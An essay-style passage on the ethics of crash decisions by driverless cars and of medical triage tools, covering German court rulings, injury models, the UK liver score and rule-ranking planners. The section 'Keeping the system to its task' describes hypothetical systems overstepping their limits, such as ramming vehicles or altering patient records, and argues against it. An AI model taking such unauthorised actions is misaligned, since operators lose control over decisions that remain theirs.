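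The safety of driverless cars compared with human drivers doesn't justify the difference between the two rules. Waymo's records suggest that cyclists could well be safer around driverless cars under either rule, but the company could offer them the same safer cars with the other rule. A better argument is that many cyclists also travel by car, so they share in both the gains and the losses. This applies to adults who own both a bicycle and a car, but not to people who cannot drive or afford a car. A designer who relies on this argument should work out the change in risk for each group separately, and drop the argument wherever a group's risk rises.

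### German law on aircraft and cars

German law has tried to set out constraints of this kind, starting with hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it as a weapon against people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in February 2006. It found that the federal government lacked the constitutional authority to use the military in this way, and that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

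The government's side had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects a human life no matter how little of it remains. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could know enough about what was happening on board. But it held that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it. This reasoning resembles Kauppinen's idea, but applies only to people whose responsibility is beyond doubt.

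In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits software in unavoidable accidents from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable, and people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

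The ban on offsetting seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. A car that swerves towards one person to avoid two reduces the number of likely injuries, but it does so by setting one person against two. One way to reconcile the two rules is by timing, so that an engineer who writes the software years earlier is reducing injuries in general, while someone who picks a victim on the spot is offsetting. The commission relied partly on this idea. It thought such programming could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally, which it does not do in the town where the cyclist is always at the side.

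A better reading distinguishes people already in danger from people who are safe. Offsetting would then mean moving a danger onto someone it did not threaten, as officials would if they killed the passengers in the plane to save a stadium. Reducing injuries would mean sparing as many of the people already in danger as possible. On this reading, rule 9 is consistent, and its last sentence singles out the worst form of offsetting. But the rule does not define "involved". A person on the pavement is clearly uninvolved and a passenger clearly involved, but a pedestrian on a crossing could be either. The commission reported that it had not fully agreed on such dilemmas.

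Parliament turned only part of this into law. The 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, which allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The number of people is not a personal characteristic, and the provision does not mention offsetting or uninvolved people. A manufacturer that followed only its wording could therefore let the vehicle in the car case steer onto the pavement, though constitutional and criminal law might still forbid this.

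English law has reached a different result in at least one case where somebody was going to die anyway. In 2000 the Court of Appeal considered conjoined twins, Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's circulation. Without an operation both would probably have died within months; separating them would save Jodie but kill Mary immediately. The judges allowed the operation. They gave weight to two facts, that nothing could save Mary and that her dependence was killing her sister, and did not hold that her life was worth less. They kept the exception narrow because English courts have refused to accept necessity as a general defence to murder since an 1884 case in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

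Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that driverless vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has no counterpart to rule 9, so a British manufacturer would have to argue about what such a driver would do. Germany's list of forbidden reasons is easier to program and to check.

### German law on intensive care

Germany went further for hospitals, though its rule is no longer in force. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ordered the legislature to protect disabled people from discrimination when a pandemic leaves too few intensive-care places. Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, a legal summary from December 2025, doctors had to decide solely by each patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and could not use disability, age or frailty as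 criteria. Two doctors with intensive-care experience generally had to examine the patient independently and agree. Doctors could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. The section applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

Unlike the last sentence of Rule 9, which rules out an option, most of section 5c rules out reasons for choosing one. In the bed case, all three patients would remain eligible, but doctors could not consider the table's figures for extra years, which lead a benefit-maximising rule to pick A. They would instead need each patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with the bed, which the table does not include. The ban on withdrawing treatment does rule out an option. If A already had the bed, doctors could not take it from her to treat B or C, whatever their chances.

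Fourteen emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the section. On 23 September 2025 the court declared it void, with two of the eight judges dissenting. As the Library of Congress explains, the rule restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and such a restriction needs a valid law. The federal parliament lacked the power to pass this one, so the court did not decide whether its content was acceptable. The court's 2021 order to protect disabled people still stands.

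The Ärztekammer Bremen, which represents the city's doctors, welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) as a defence of their freedom to choose treatment. According to the law firm Heuking's note *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), doctors now decide at their own discretion within professional standards and may not apply the old criteria mechanically where that would conflict with proper care. A triage tool with section 5c still built in could therefore get a doctor into legal trouble.

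The power to legislate now lies with the sixteen states. In December 2025 Berlin's government told Wahlen, a Green member of its parliament, that it wanted identical rules in every state and that the states were still discussing how to proceed (Wahlen, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). In Bremen the opposition asked for a state bill and an interim rule in the meantime (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026). When the state health ministers met in June 2026, a uniform approach to triage was on the agenda (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

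Disability organisations want stricter limits than the old ones. In April 2026 their national council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, published its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. It would exclude long-term life expectancy and any judgement about quality of life from triage decisions. Where several patients have a real chance of surviving with treatment, it would also forbid doctors to compare their chances, because survival estimates can reflect stereotypes about disability.

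That last demand would mean saving fewer patients. Jason and Alessandro, the two ventilator patients, have a 90% and a 10% chance of recovery. If doctors may not compare them and must draw lots, they will save an average of five patients in every ten such pairs instead of nine. In the bed case, if all three patients had a real chance, no measure of benefit could separate them, and the tie-breaker alone would decide. The fear of stereotyping is well founded, but it seems a better reason to check the estimates than to ignore a difference as large as the one between Jason and Alessandro.

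### Keeping the system to its task

The constraints so far protect the people at risk. Another limits the system to actions that belong to its assigned task. A driverless car may brake, steer and stop, but it may not ram another vehicle to clear a path or push one into a junction as a shield, even if it calculates that doing so has the greatest expected benefit. A triage tool may rank patients for a bed, but it may not change a ventilator's settings, cancel another patient's operation or alter a record to make the patient it ranks first eligible.

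One reason is that engineers have tested how well the car predicts the results of braking and steering, but not of ramming, so its estimate for a ramming manoeuvre deserves little trust. Another is that the system's authority is limited. A hospital that buys a tool to rank patients has not agreed to let it run the ward, and the doctors responsible for the other patients need to know which decisions are still theirs.

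The objection is that the limit will sometimes forbid a rescue. An empty driverless van might be able to block a runaway lorry before it reaches a crowd, and many people would admire a human driver who did that. The owners can allow for such cases by testing the action, agreeing on when to use it, and then adding it to the van's task. The constraint forbids the van from adding the action itself during an emergency, based on an untested calculation.

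Designers can also define the task too narrowly. If the software may never leave the carriageway, a car beside an empty pavement will treat the harm ahead as unavoidable, when a human driver would steer onto the pavement to avoid it. The task should therefore include harmless escape manoeuvres, and other constraints should restrict harmful ones.

### The car case after the constraints

So mounting an empty pavement can be part of the car's task. In the car case, however, another constraint rules out the pavement. The car may not steer danger onto someone outside the traffic who would otherwise be safe, as long as some other option avoids doing so. This constraint covers the bystander but not the passenger, who is part of the traffic, or the two pedestrians, who are already in the car's path. That leaves the lane, at 0.16 expected deaths, and the barrier, at 0.12.

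The condition about other options prevents a deadlock. In a narrow street with bystanders on both sides and a child on a crossing ahead, every path might endanger somebody uninvolved. The constraint would then rule out none of them, and the car would be in the same position as Foot's tram driver, who should do the least injury he can.

Utilitarians would dispute the constraint because it increases expected deaths. If the car hits the barrier instead of using the pavement, the increase is 0.02, or one additional death in every 50 such dilemmas. If the later steps choose the lane, it is 0.06, or about one in 17. Utilitarians would add that exposing the man on the pavement to a 10% risk is not sacrificing him in the way that the missile would have sacrificed the plane's passengers, who would certainly have died. The constraint's defenders can accept the additional expected deaths but reject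 this distinction, since the car would still be moving a serious danger from people on the road to a man who had no part in it.

Foot's example also counts against the constraint, because her driver may steer towards the one man on the other track. But all six of her workmen are on the tracks. In a 1976 article, Thomson imagined a disused track where the mayor has set out picnic tables for hospital patients and promised that no trolley will ever come that way. She thought this promise gives the patient at the table a claim that the workmen lack. A kerb is similar to such a promise, because people rely on it when they let go of their children's hands.

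Supporters of the rule chosen in advance have a stronger case here than they had with the cyclists. Nearly everyone walks on pavements, and nearly everyone steps into the road without looking at some time, so the positions are close to interchangeable. If so, a rule that let cars swerve onto the pavement would slightly lower almost everyone's risk. But people would know about the rule, and those on the pavement would have to watch for cars swerving to avoid someone else, which young children and blind people could not do. The gain is also uncertain, because the lead of 0.02 is smaller than each estimate's standard error of 0.05.

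Kauppinen would agree about an innocent walker, but he would also make the choice depend on why the pedestrians were in the road. He would keep the car in its lane if they had stepped out recklessly and send it into the barrier if a broken signal had misled them. Because the car cannot determine which of these happened, the bounded rule permits either option.

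## Estimating the expected harm of each option

In the car case, the constraints leave the lane and the barrier. The designers of a real car would have to calculate the expected harm $H(o)$ of each option $o$ from measurements, using a version of Goodall's formula that counts each person separately:

$$H(o) = \sum_{i}\sum_{s} P_i(s \mid o)\,w(s)$$

Here $P_i(s \mid o)$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers injury $s$ under option $o$, and $w(s)$ is the weight given to the severity of that injury. In the car case, a death has a weight of 1 and any other injury has a weight of 0, so the expected harm is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 for the lane and 0.12 for the barrier.

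Estimating the probabilities and choosing the weights are less separate than they look in the formula, because a model can predict only the outcomes its builders chose to record.

### From speed to injury

For a pedestrian, the speed of the impact matters most. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, simulated a car with two occupants that must hit either two pedestrians or a rigid barrier, 10 metres ahead. In one run the car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it hits at about 62 km/h:

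$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 10} \approx 17.3 \text{ m/s}$$

Crash records turn that speed into a risk of death. One of the studies that Pickering and Burnham use is by Rosén and Sander, who fitted this curve to German records in 2009, with $v$ in km/h:

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6.9 - 0.09v}}$$

The risk is 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 22% at 62. In the car case, the 8% risk to each pedestrian in the lane corresponds on this curve to an impact at 49.5 km/h, and the bystander's 10% risk to one at about 52. A car that misjudged its impact speed by 3 km/h could therefore mistake one risk for the other.

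When a car hits a barrier, its structure absorbs much of the impact before it reaches the passengers, so Pickering and Burnham estimated how far the front of the car would crumple. They treated the car as a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, which gives a maximum crush of $v\sqrt{m/k}$ at impact speed $v$. Their Toyota Yaris has a crumple zone 0.59 metres deep, and they count any deeper crush as high risk because the cabin starts to deform. Two occupants of 80 kg each raise the car's mass from 1,247 to 1,407 kg, which deepens the crush by about 6%.

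One method uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to the next, to convert metres of crush and a pedestrian's impact speed into a common harm score. The car then takes the path with the lower score. Whoever sets the conversion decides how much danger to a passenger equals a given danger to a pedestrian.

When two vehicles collide, the sudden change in each one's velocity is a better guide than its speed. This change is the basis of a measure of harm from de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, a group that included Katherine Evans. They multiply it by a constant for the road user's physical vulnerability. If the vehicles stick together on impact, as the group assumes, the change for vehicle $k$ when it hits vehicle $l$ is:

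$$\Delta v_k = \frac{m_l}{m_k + m_l}\sqrt{v_k^2 + v_l^2 - 2v_k v_l\cos\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,400 kg car and a 2,100 kg van each travel at 14 m/s. If they collide head-on, the car's velocity changes by 16.8 m/s and the van's by 11.2 m/s. If they meet at a right angle, the car's changes by 11.9 m/s, but a door protects people less than a bonnet does. The measure also allows for imperfect steering. The car usually has an 80% chance of following its chosen path and a 10% chance of drifting onto each neighbouring one, and its expected harm is the average over all three, weighted by these probabilities.

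Some of the simplifications would matter in a real crash. A full minibus counts as one road user, the same as a car with only its driver. Using one constant for each type of road user also ignores where the impact lands. The group wanted curves that accounted for angle and mass, but such detailed data was scarce. More recent planners estimate the probability of a serious injury directly. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) does this with curves fitted to crash records.

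More accurate injury predictions can also put careful people at greater risk. If only one of two cyclists is wearing a helmet, that cyclist has the lower risk of injury, so a car that minimises expected harm would steer towards them. Older pedestrians die more often at the same impact speed, so a car that could tell people's ages would tend to steer towards the young. Pickering and Burnham keep the pedestrians' age fixed for simplicity. This makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, but it is probably the right choice for a car anyway, because predicting injuries from age would have much the same effect as weighing people by personal characteristics, which German law forbids.

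### From vital signs to survival

Hospitals have more information to work with. A patient's age, diagnosis and test results go into a survival model, which uses the records of earlier patients to estimate the chance that someone like this will still be alive after any given time. Running the model with and without treatment produces two curves, and the area between them is the expected gain:

$$G = \int_0^T \left[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\right]dt$$

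$S_1(t)$ is the chance of being alive at time $t$ with the treatment, $S_0(t)$ is the chance without it, and $T$ is the horizon, the length of time the calculation covers. The gains of 8, 7 and 4 years in the bed case could come from a calculation like this.

After a bombing or a plane crash, there may be no test results and nobody free to take a pulse. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, runs the Triage Challenge, a competition in which robots must find casualties and assess them without touching them. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came fourth of eleven in the first round. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), on the same trial, reports that the team used three four-legged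 robots and two drones.

Separate programs each looked for one sign, such as heavy bleeding, laboured breathing or closed eyes. A Bayesian network, which links causes to effects and holds a table of probabilities for each link, then combined their reports. No suitable records of mass-casualty events existed, so three emergency-medicine experts described the links in words and engineers turned the words into probabilities. "Almost always" became a value between 0.8 and 0.95. They put the chance of closed eyes at 0.7 for a casualty with a head wound.

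A system can also use the network to infer causes from effects. Suppose that 30% of casualties have a head wound and that 20% of the others have their eyes closed (both figures are invented). Among 100 casualties, 21 of the 30 with a head wound would have closed eyes, as would 14 of the 70 without one. A casualty with closed eyes would therefore have a 60% probability of a head wound (21 in 35), up from 30%.

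The robots assessed 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, with nine findings to report for each.

| Result | Detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the battlefield scenario (11 casualties) | 25 of 132 | 61 of 132 |
| Points in the convoy scenario (9 casualties) | 16 of 108 | 45 of 108 |
| Findings reported | 55 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| Findings reported correctly | 25 of 180 | 96 of 180 |

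Most of the improvement came from the robots reporting more findings. The share of reported findings that were correct rose only from just under half to 56%. For severe bleeding, which is reported as either present or absent, the full system was right in 12 of its 19 reports, not far above chance. The trial was also small, and a hardware fault removed a third scenario from the results. The robots can tell medics whom to look at, but they do not estimate anyone's chance of survival, so their reports cannot yet provide the estimated gains that a rule like the one in the bed case needs.

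### Lives, years and good years

Even perfect predictions would not determine who benefits most. Suppose two patients need the same treatment and will both die soon without it. The older patient has a 90% chance of surviving with treatment and would then live six years in fairly good health. The younger has a 60% chance and would then live fifteen years with a serious illness. Health economists use quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year of life from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Here the weights are 0.9 for the older patient and 0.5 for the younger.

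| Unit | Older patient | Younger patient | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 0.90 | 0.60 | Older |
| Life-years | 5.4 | 9.0 | Younger |
| Life-years within five years | 4.5 | 3.0 | Older |
| QALYs | 4.9 | 4.5 | Older |

Taken literally, counting lives would treat an operation that adds a week of life as equal to one that adds forty years. The argument for counting this way is that each person stands to lose everything, however much time they have left. Savulescu and colleagues explain that for a utilitarian, the number of lives saved does not matter in itself, only how long and how good those lives would be. They apply this to decisions about lockdowns as well as ventilators. Estimates from early in the pandemic put the average loss from a Covid-19 death at 11 years, so by this measure preventing one would do less good than preventing the death of a child.

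Quality weights are more controversial. If a disability lowers the weight of someone's years to 0.7, that person needs to gain about 43% more years than a person in full health to have an equal claim to treatment. In March 2020 the civil rights office of the US health department warned hospitals against denying care to disabled people based on assessments of their quality of life. But an estimate that leaves out quality gives no value to a treatment that relieves years of pain without extending life.

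The bed case involves the same choice of unit. Its table measures benefit in life-years, which favours A. If the bed removed each patient's short-term risk of death entirely, it would prevent 0.10 expected deaths if given to A, 0.45 if given to B and 0.60 if given to C. The sickest-first rule would then save the most lives in the short term, so it would also maximise a benefit, measured in lives saved instead of life-years.

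### The British liver score

The United Kingdom has allocated livers by predicted benefit since March 2018. Most countries rank patients by urgency alone, using a score that predicts who will die soonest on the waiting list. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the British Transplant Benefit Score instead uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much survival a transplant would add. It applies to most adults on the ordinary waiting list, but patients who will die very soon without a liver come before them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the official aims as gaining more life-years and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

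The score is the area between two survival curves over five years. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's designers built the two models from the national transplant registry and tested them on patient records they had held back. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not worsen.

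The horizon mattered a great deal for younger patients. In 2024 Attia and colleagues modelled the score at different ages, using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual blood-test measure but had very different scores.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
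| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is 1,826 days, and both groups come close to that limit with a transplant, so the score depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without one. A 30-year-old may live for decades with a new liver, but survival beyond the fifth year doesn't count. Many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach a score that older patients could reach before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

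A longer horizon would narrow the gap but not clearly reverse it. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants over more than twelve years. The survival benefit was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. Doctors choose who gets a transplant, so the operation may not account for all of the difference in survival. Even so, much of the British score's two-to-one advantage for older patients seems to come from the cut-off. The advantage also depends on the prediction that they would die three times as soon without a transplant, and a longer horizon would not correct an error in that prediction.

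In April 2025, seven patient groups objected to the score in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked for survival beyond five years to count and for the decision to consider quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that usually appears in early adulthood. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year, but such suffering does not raise a score based on survival.

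Officials have changed parts of the model since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that they re-estimated the survival curves in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme began and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so the early improvement has not held in every year.

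A formal review has recommended a larger redesign. Under the draft proposals, reported in PSC Support's September 2025 statement *NLOS*, the score would no longer include age as an unadjusted variable. It would reflect need and include quality of life, and patients could appeal against their priority. The organ service's medical director announced in the December 2025 and January 2026 *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that implementation would follow (Manas, 2025). The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 listed two changes, neither to the score.

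### Harmed compared with what?

Harm also depends on what an outcome is compared with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a default. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the default is the crash with the stationary car, the self-driving car did not harm Bob, because that crash would have injured him much more severely. It did harm him if the default is the skilful swerve he believes he would have made. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage of their definition, since it shows that the disagreement is about which default to use.

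The default doesn't affect the ranking when gains and losses are simply added up. In the bed case, if the default is that nobody gets the bed, giving it to A, B or C gains 8, 7 or 4 years. If the default is a bed for everyone, the same choices lose 11, 12 or 15 years, so A still comes first. The default matters when losses count for more than missed gains. Suppose C already has the bed and would gain four years by keeping it. If the bed went to A instead, A would gain eight years and C would lose four. Moving A in is better on a plain sum, but worse if losses count more than twice as much as gains.

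A badly chosen default can also decide the car case by itself. If the default is staying in the lane and the software counts only harms, hitting the two pedestrians harms nobody by definition, while hitting the barrier harms the passenger, so the car would never leave its lane. It is safer to measure everyone's harm from their condition just before the emergency, and to use the constraints to determine whom the car may endanger.

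### Harms that do not fit on one scale

Adding harms together assumes that they can all be measured on one scale. The simplest scale, which counts units of painful stimulus, can conflict with people's preferences. Savulescu and colleagues compare 100 mild pains of one unit each with one excruciating pain of 75 units, where every pain lasts ten minutes. The mild pains add up to more units, but most people would rather have them, spread over a lifetime, than the excruciating one. A designer can account for this by giving severe pain far more weight than its share of the units.

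Other comparisons cannot be settled by assigning weights. Suppose losing a leg seems neither better nor worse than losing one's hearing. If the two were equally bad, a slightly better artificial leg would make losing the leg the lesser harm. But most people who could not choose before would still be unable to choose, so the harms are not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent them. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable.

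Under the bounded rule, a designer can compare different kinds of harm using a range of weights instead of a single one. This answers the objection that the harms share no common scale better than the usual reply, which is that societies make these comparisons all the time. Courts award damages for lost legs and lost hearing, and road authorities choose which dangerous junction to rebuild. Those decisions show that people have to choose, but not that a common scale guided them.

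Suppose a car can go left, with 0.10 expected deaths and 0.30 expected serious injuries, or right, with 0.12 deaths and 0.10 serious injuries. If a serious injury counts as $w$ deaths, the totals are $0.10 + 0.30w$ and $0.12 + 0.10w$, and going right is better whenever $w$ is above 0.1. If everyone the designer consults puts $w$ between 0.2 and 0.5, the car should go right, and they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If their answers run from 0.05 to 0.5, neither option is better across the whole range, so the rule treats them as tied. Like Raz's ties, this one survives a small improvement to one option, such as cutting the expected injuries on the left from 0.30 to 0.29. Someone who thinks that no number of injuries could outweigh a death should ask for a constraint instead of a weight.

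### Where the estimates go wrong

Risk estimates are well calibrated if, of all the people to whom they assign a 10% risk of death, about one in ten die. Poor calibration matters little when it affects every option equally, since doubling every risk in the car case would leave the options in the same order. It matters more when it affects only one group. Some of the pedestrian studies that Pickering and Burnham discuss are decades old, and they point out that vehicle design has improved since. If old data overstated the pedestrians' risk by a third, the true figure would be 6% each, and the lane and the barrier would both have an expected harm of 0.12.

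Errors can also spread from one estimate to another. In the robots' 2025 trial report, Rusiecki and colleagues explain that the detectors gave no measure of their confidence and that the network treated each label as certain. If a detector mislabelled a folded leg as an amputation, the network would therefore estimate the probability of severe bleeding at 0.8 or more.

A survival model can never have some of the data it needs, because surgeons try to give livers to the patients who would soon die, and nobody finds out how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. The model has to estimate this from people who stayed on the waiting list, who may have been healthier in ways the records do not show. The score also gives no weight to anything that has not been quantified, such as the exhaustion of a long wait. PSC Support notes that the review found too few validated tools for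 measuring quality of life in these patients, so more of these tools will be needed before the score can include it.

Proxies cause a different kind of error. A hospital stay suggests serious illness, but it also depends on how readily the hospital admits people, which is a reason for caution about a factor like the one the liver scheme dropped in 2023, even though it was statistically significant. The best-known case is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them at the same level of need. They estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 18% to 47%.

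## Ranking the options and deciding when they are tied

The car has two options left, the lane at 0.16 expected deaths and the barrier at 0.12. The hospital has three patients, with expected gains of 8, 7 and 4 years. To get a ranking, a designer must combine such figures with the constraints. The designer can rank rules by importance, add everything up with weights, or weigh the verdicts of rival moral theories. None of these methods shows whether the estimates are accurate enough to support the ranking, so the designer also needs a test for ties.

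### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its driverless cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome fully complies and rises with the size of the violation. A speed-limit rule could score how long the car stays above 45 km/h, and a rule against collisions could score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is forbidden altogether, because the car must still do something when every option breaks a rule.

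The designer then ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it breaks a rule more badly, it also breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. In symbols, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ when

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the road. Path $a$ runs into the obstacle. Path $b$ stays in the lane but passes too close to it. Paths $c$ and $d$ cross the lane line and keep a safe distance, but $d$ is slightly longer. The rule to get past the obstacle ranks highest, and the rule to keep the path short ranks lowest. The rules to stay in the lane and to keep a safe distance rank in the middle, with no order between them. The other three paths are therefore better than $a$, and $c$ is better than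 $d$ because it is shorter. But $b$ and $c$ are incomparable, since each breaks a rule that the other obeys. The designer can rank one of the two rules above the other, merge them into a weighted sum, or leave the choice to whoever builds the car.

The same can happen in the car case. Suppose the top rule forbids redirecting danger onto uninvolved people, and below it are two unranked rules, one protecting pedestrians in the road and the other protecting passengers. The pavement ranks last because it is the only option that breaks the top rule. The lane and the barrier are incomparable, and the bounded rule treats incomparable options as tied. More accurate estimates would not show whether the lane or the barrier is better, because nobody has decided how to weigh harm to pedestrians against harm to passengers. If a single rule counted everyone's expected deaths instead, the barrier would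 rank first.

Ranking rules by who is to blame can lead to a worse crash. Censi and colleagues gave nuTonomy's planner false detections of two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit, at a higher speed, the vehicle coming the wrong way. This ranking protects people who are driving correctly, but it also protects the manufacturer from lawsuits. Censi and colleagues think that public regulation should settle the priorities for safety and liability. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts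 or Singapore would take about 200.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) avoids gaps in the ranking by requiring any two rules to have either a definite order or equal rank. The controller first tries to obey every rule. If it cannot, it relaxes the least important rules first and breaks them as little as possible. Reviewers can use the same ranking after a drive to reject the car's path if the controller can find one that breaks the rules less.

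### Adding everything up

In a weighted sum, enough of one thing can make up for a lack of another. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, whose injury curves came up in the previous section, mostly works this way, but it starts with a filter. It generates many possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each path. If some paths stay below a maximum acceptable risk, it chooses among those and also considers comfort and travel time. If none do, it compares the remaining paths by risk alone, using this cost:

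$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Here $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone nearby, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people. $J_M$ depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. $J_R$ reduces the cost of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, though never to zero. The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts. (The printed equation repeats $J_B$ in its last term, but the accompanying text describes $J_R$.)

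In the car case, all three options would exceed any sensible limit on risk, so the filter would remove none of them. The worst harm is a death on every path, so $J_M$ does not separate them either. Without the responsibility term, which Geisslinger and colleagues also left out of their tests, the other two terms give these figures for the four people involved:

| Option | Average risk | Average difference between two people | Sum with equal weights |
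|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.093 |
| Barrier | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Pavement | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

The pavement ranks first because none of these terms protects an uninvolved person. If a constraint removes it, the barrier ranks first by 0.003. But if equality counts more than one and a half times as much as average risk, the lane ranks first, because it spreads the danger over two people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism that the planner's principles can directly oppose each other, as equality and average risk do here. An error of 0.05 in the lane's expected deaths would change its average risk by 0.0125, nearly four times the barrier's lead. The planner would still pick the barrier, because a weighted sum doesn't treat close scores as tied unless someone adds a rule for it.

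Geisslinger and colleagues gave the planner's principles equal weight and compared it with a selfish planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their planner reduced the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, by more than it increased the car's own. But in the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners, a discrepancy the group attributes partly to the small number of crashes. They leave the weights to a future social consensus, although the car case shows that the weights can determine who gets hit.

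Later planners changed what goes into the sum. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that risk looks different to each road user. For instance, a driver who has the autonomous car in a blind spot cannot predict what it will do. Their planner therefore averages the risk from the car's perspective and from everyone else's. Compared with a planner that considered only the car's perspective, it raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% across 683 simulated scenarios. Considering only the other road users gave the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. The scenarios were ordinary merging, turning and motorway driving, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car.

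Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a system by trial and error to drive efficiently while keeping a similar expected risk cost below a fixed limit. Whenever the cost exceeds the limit in training, the penalty for risk rises. This is closer to a constraint than a weighted sum is, because in principle no gain in speed can justify exceeding the limit. But the limit applies to the total risk accumulated while driving, so it does not forbid any particular path in an emergency.

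### Weighing moral theories

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, apply a method from *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Constraints first remove the forbidden options. Each theory then scores the rest, and the designer weights those scores by credence, which is how likely the designer thinks each theory is to be right:

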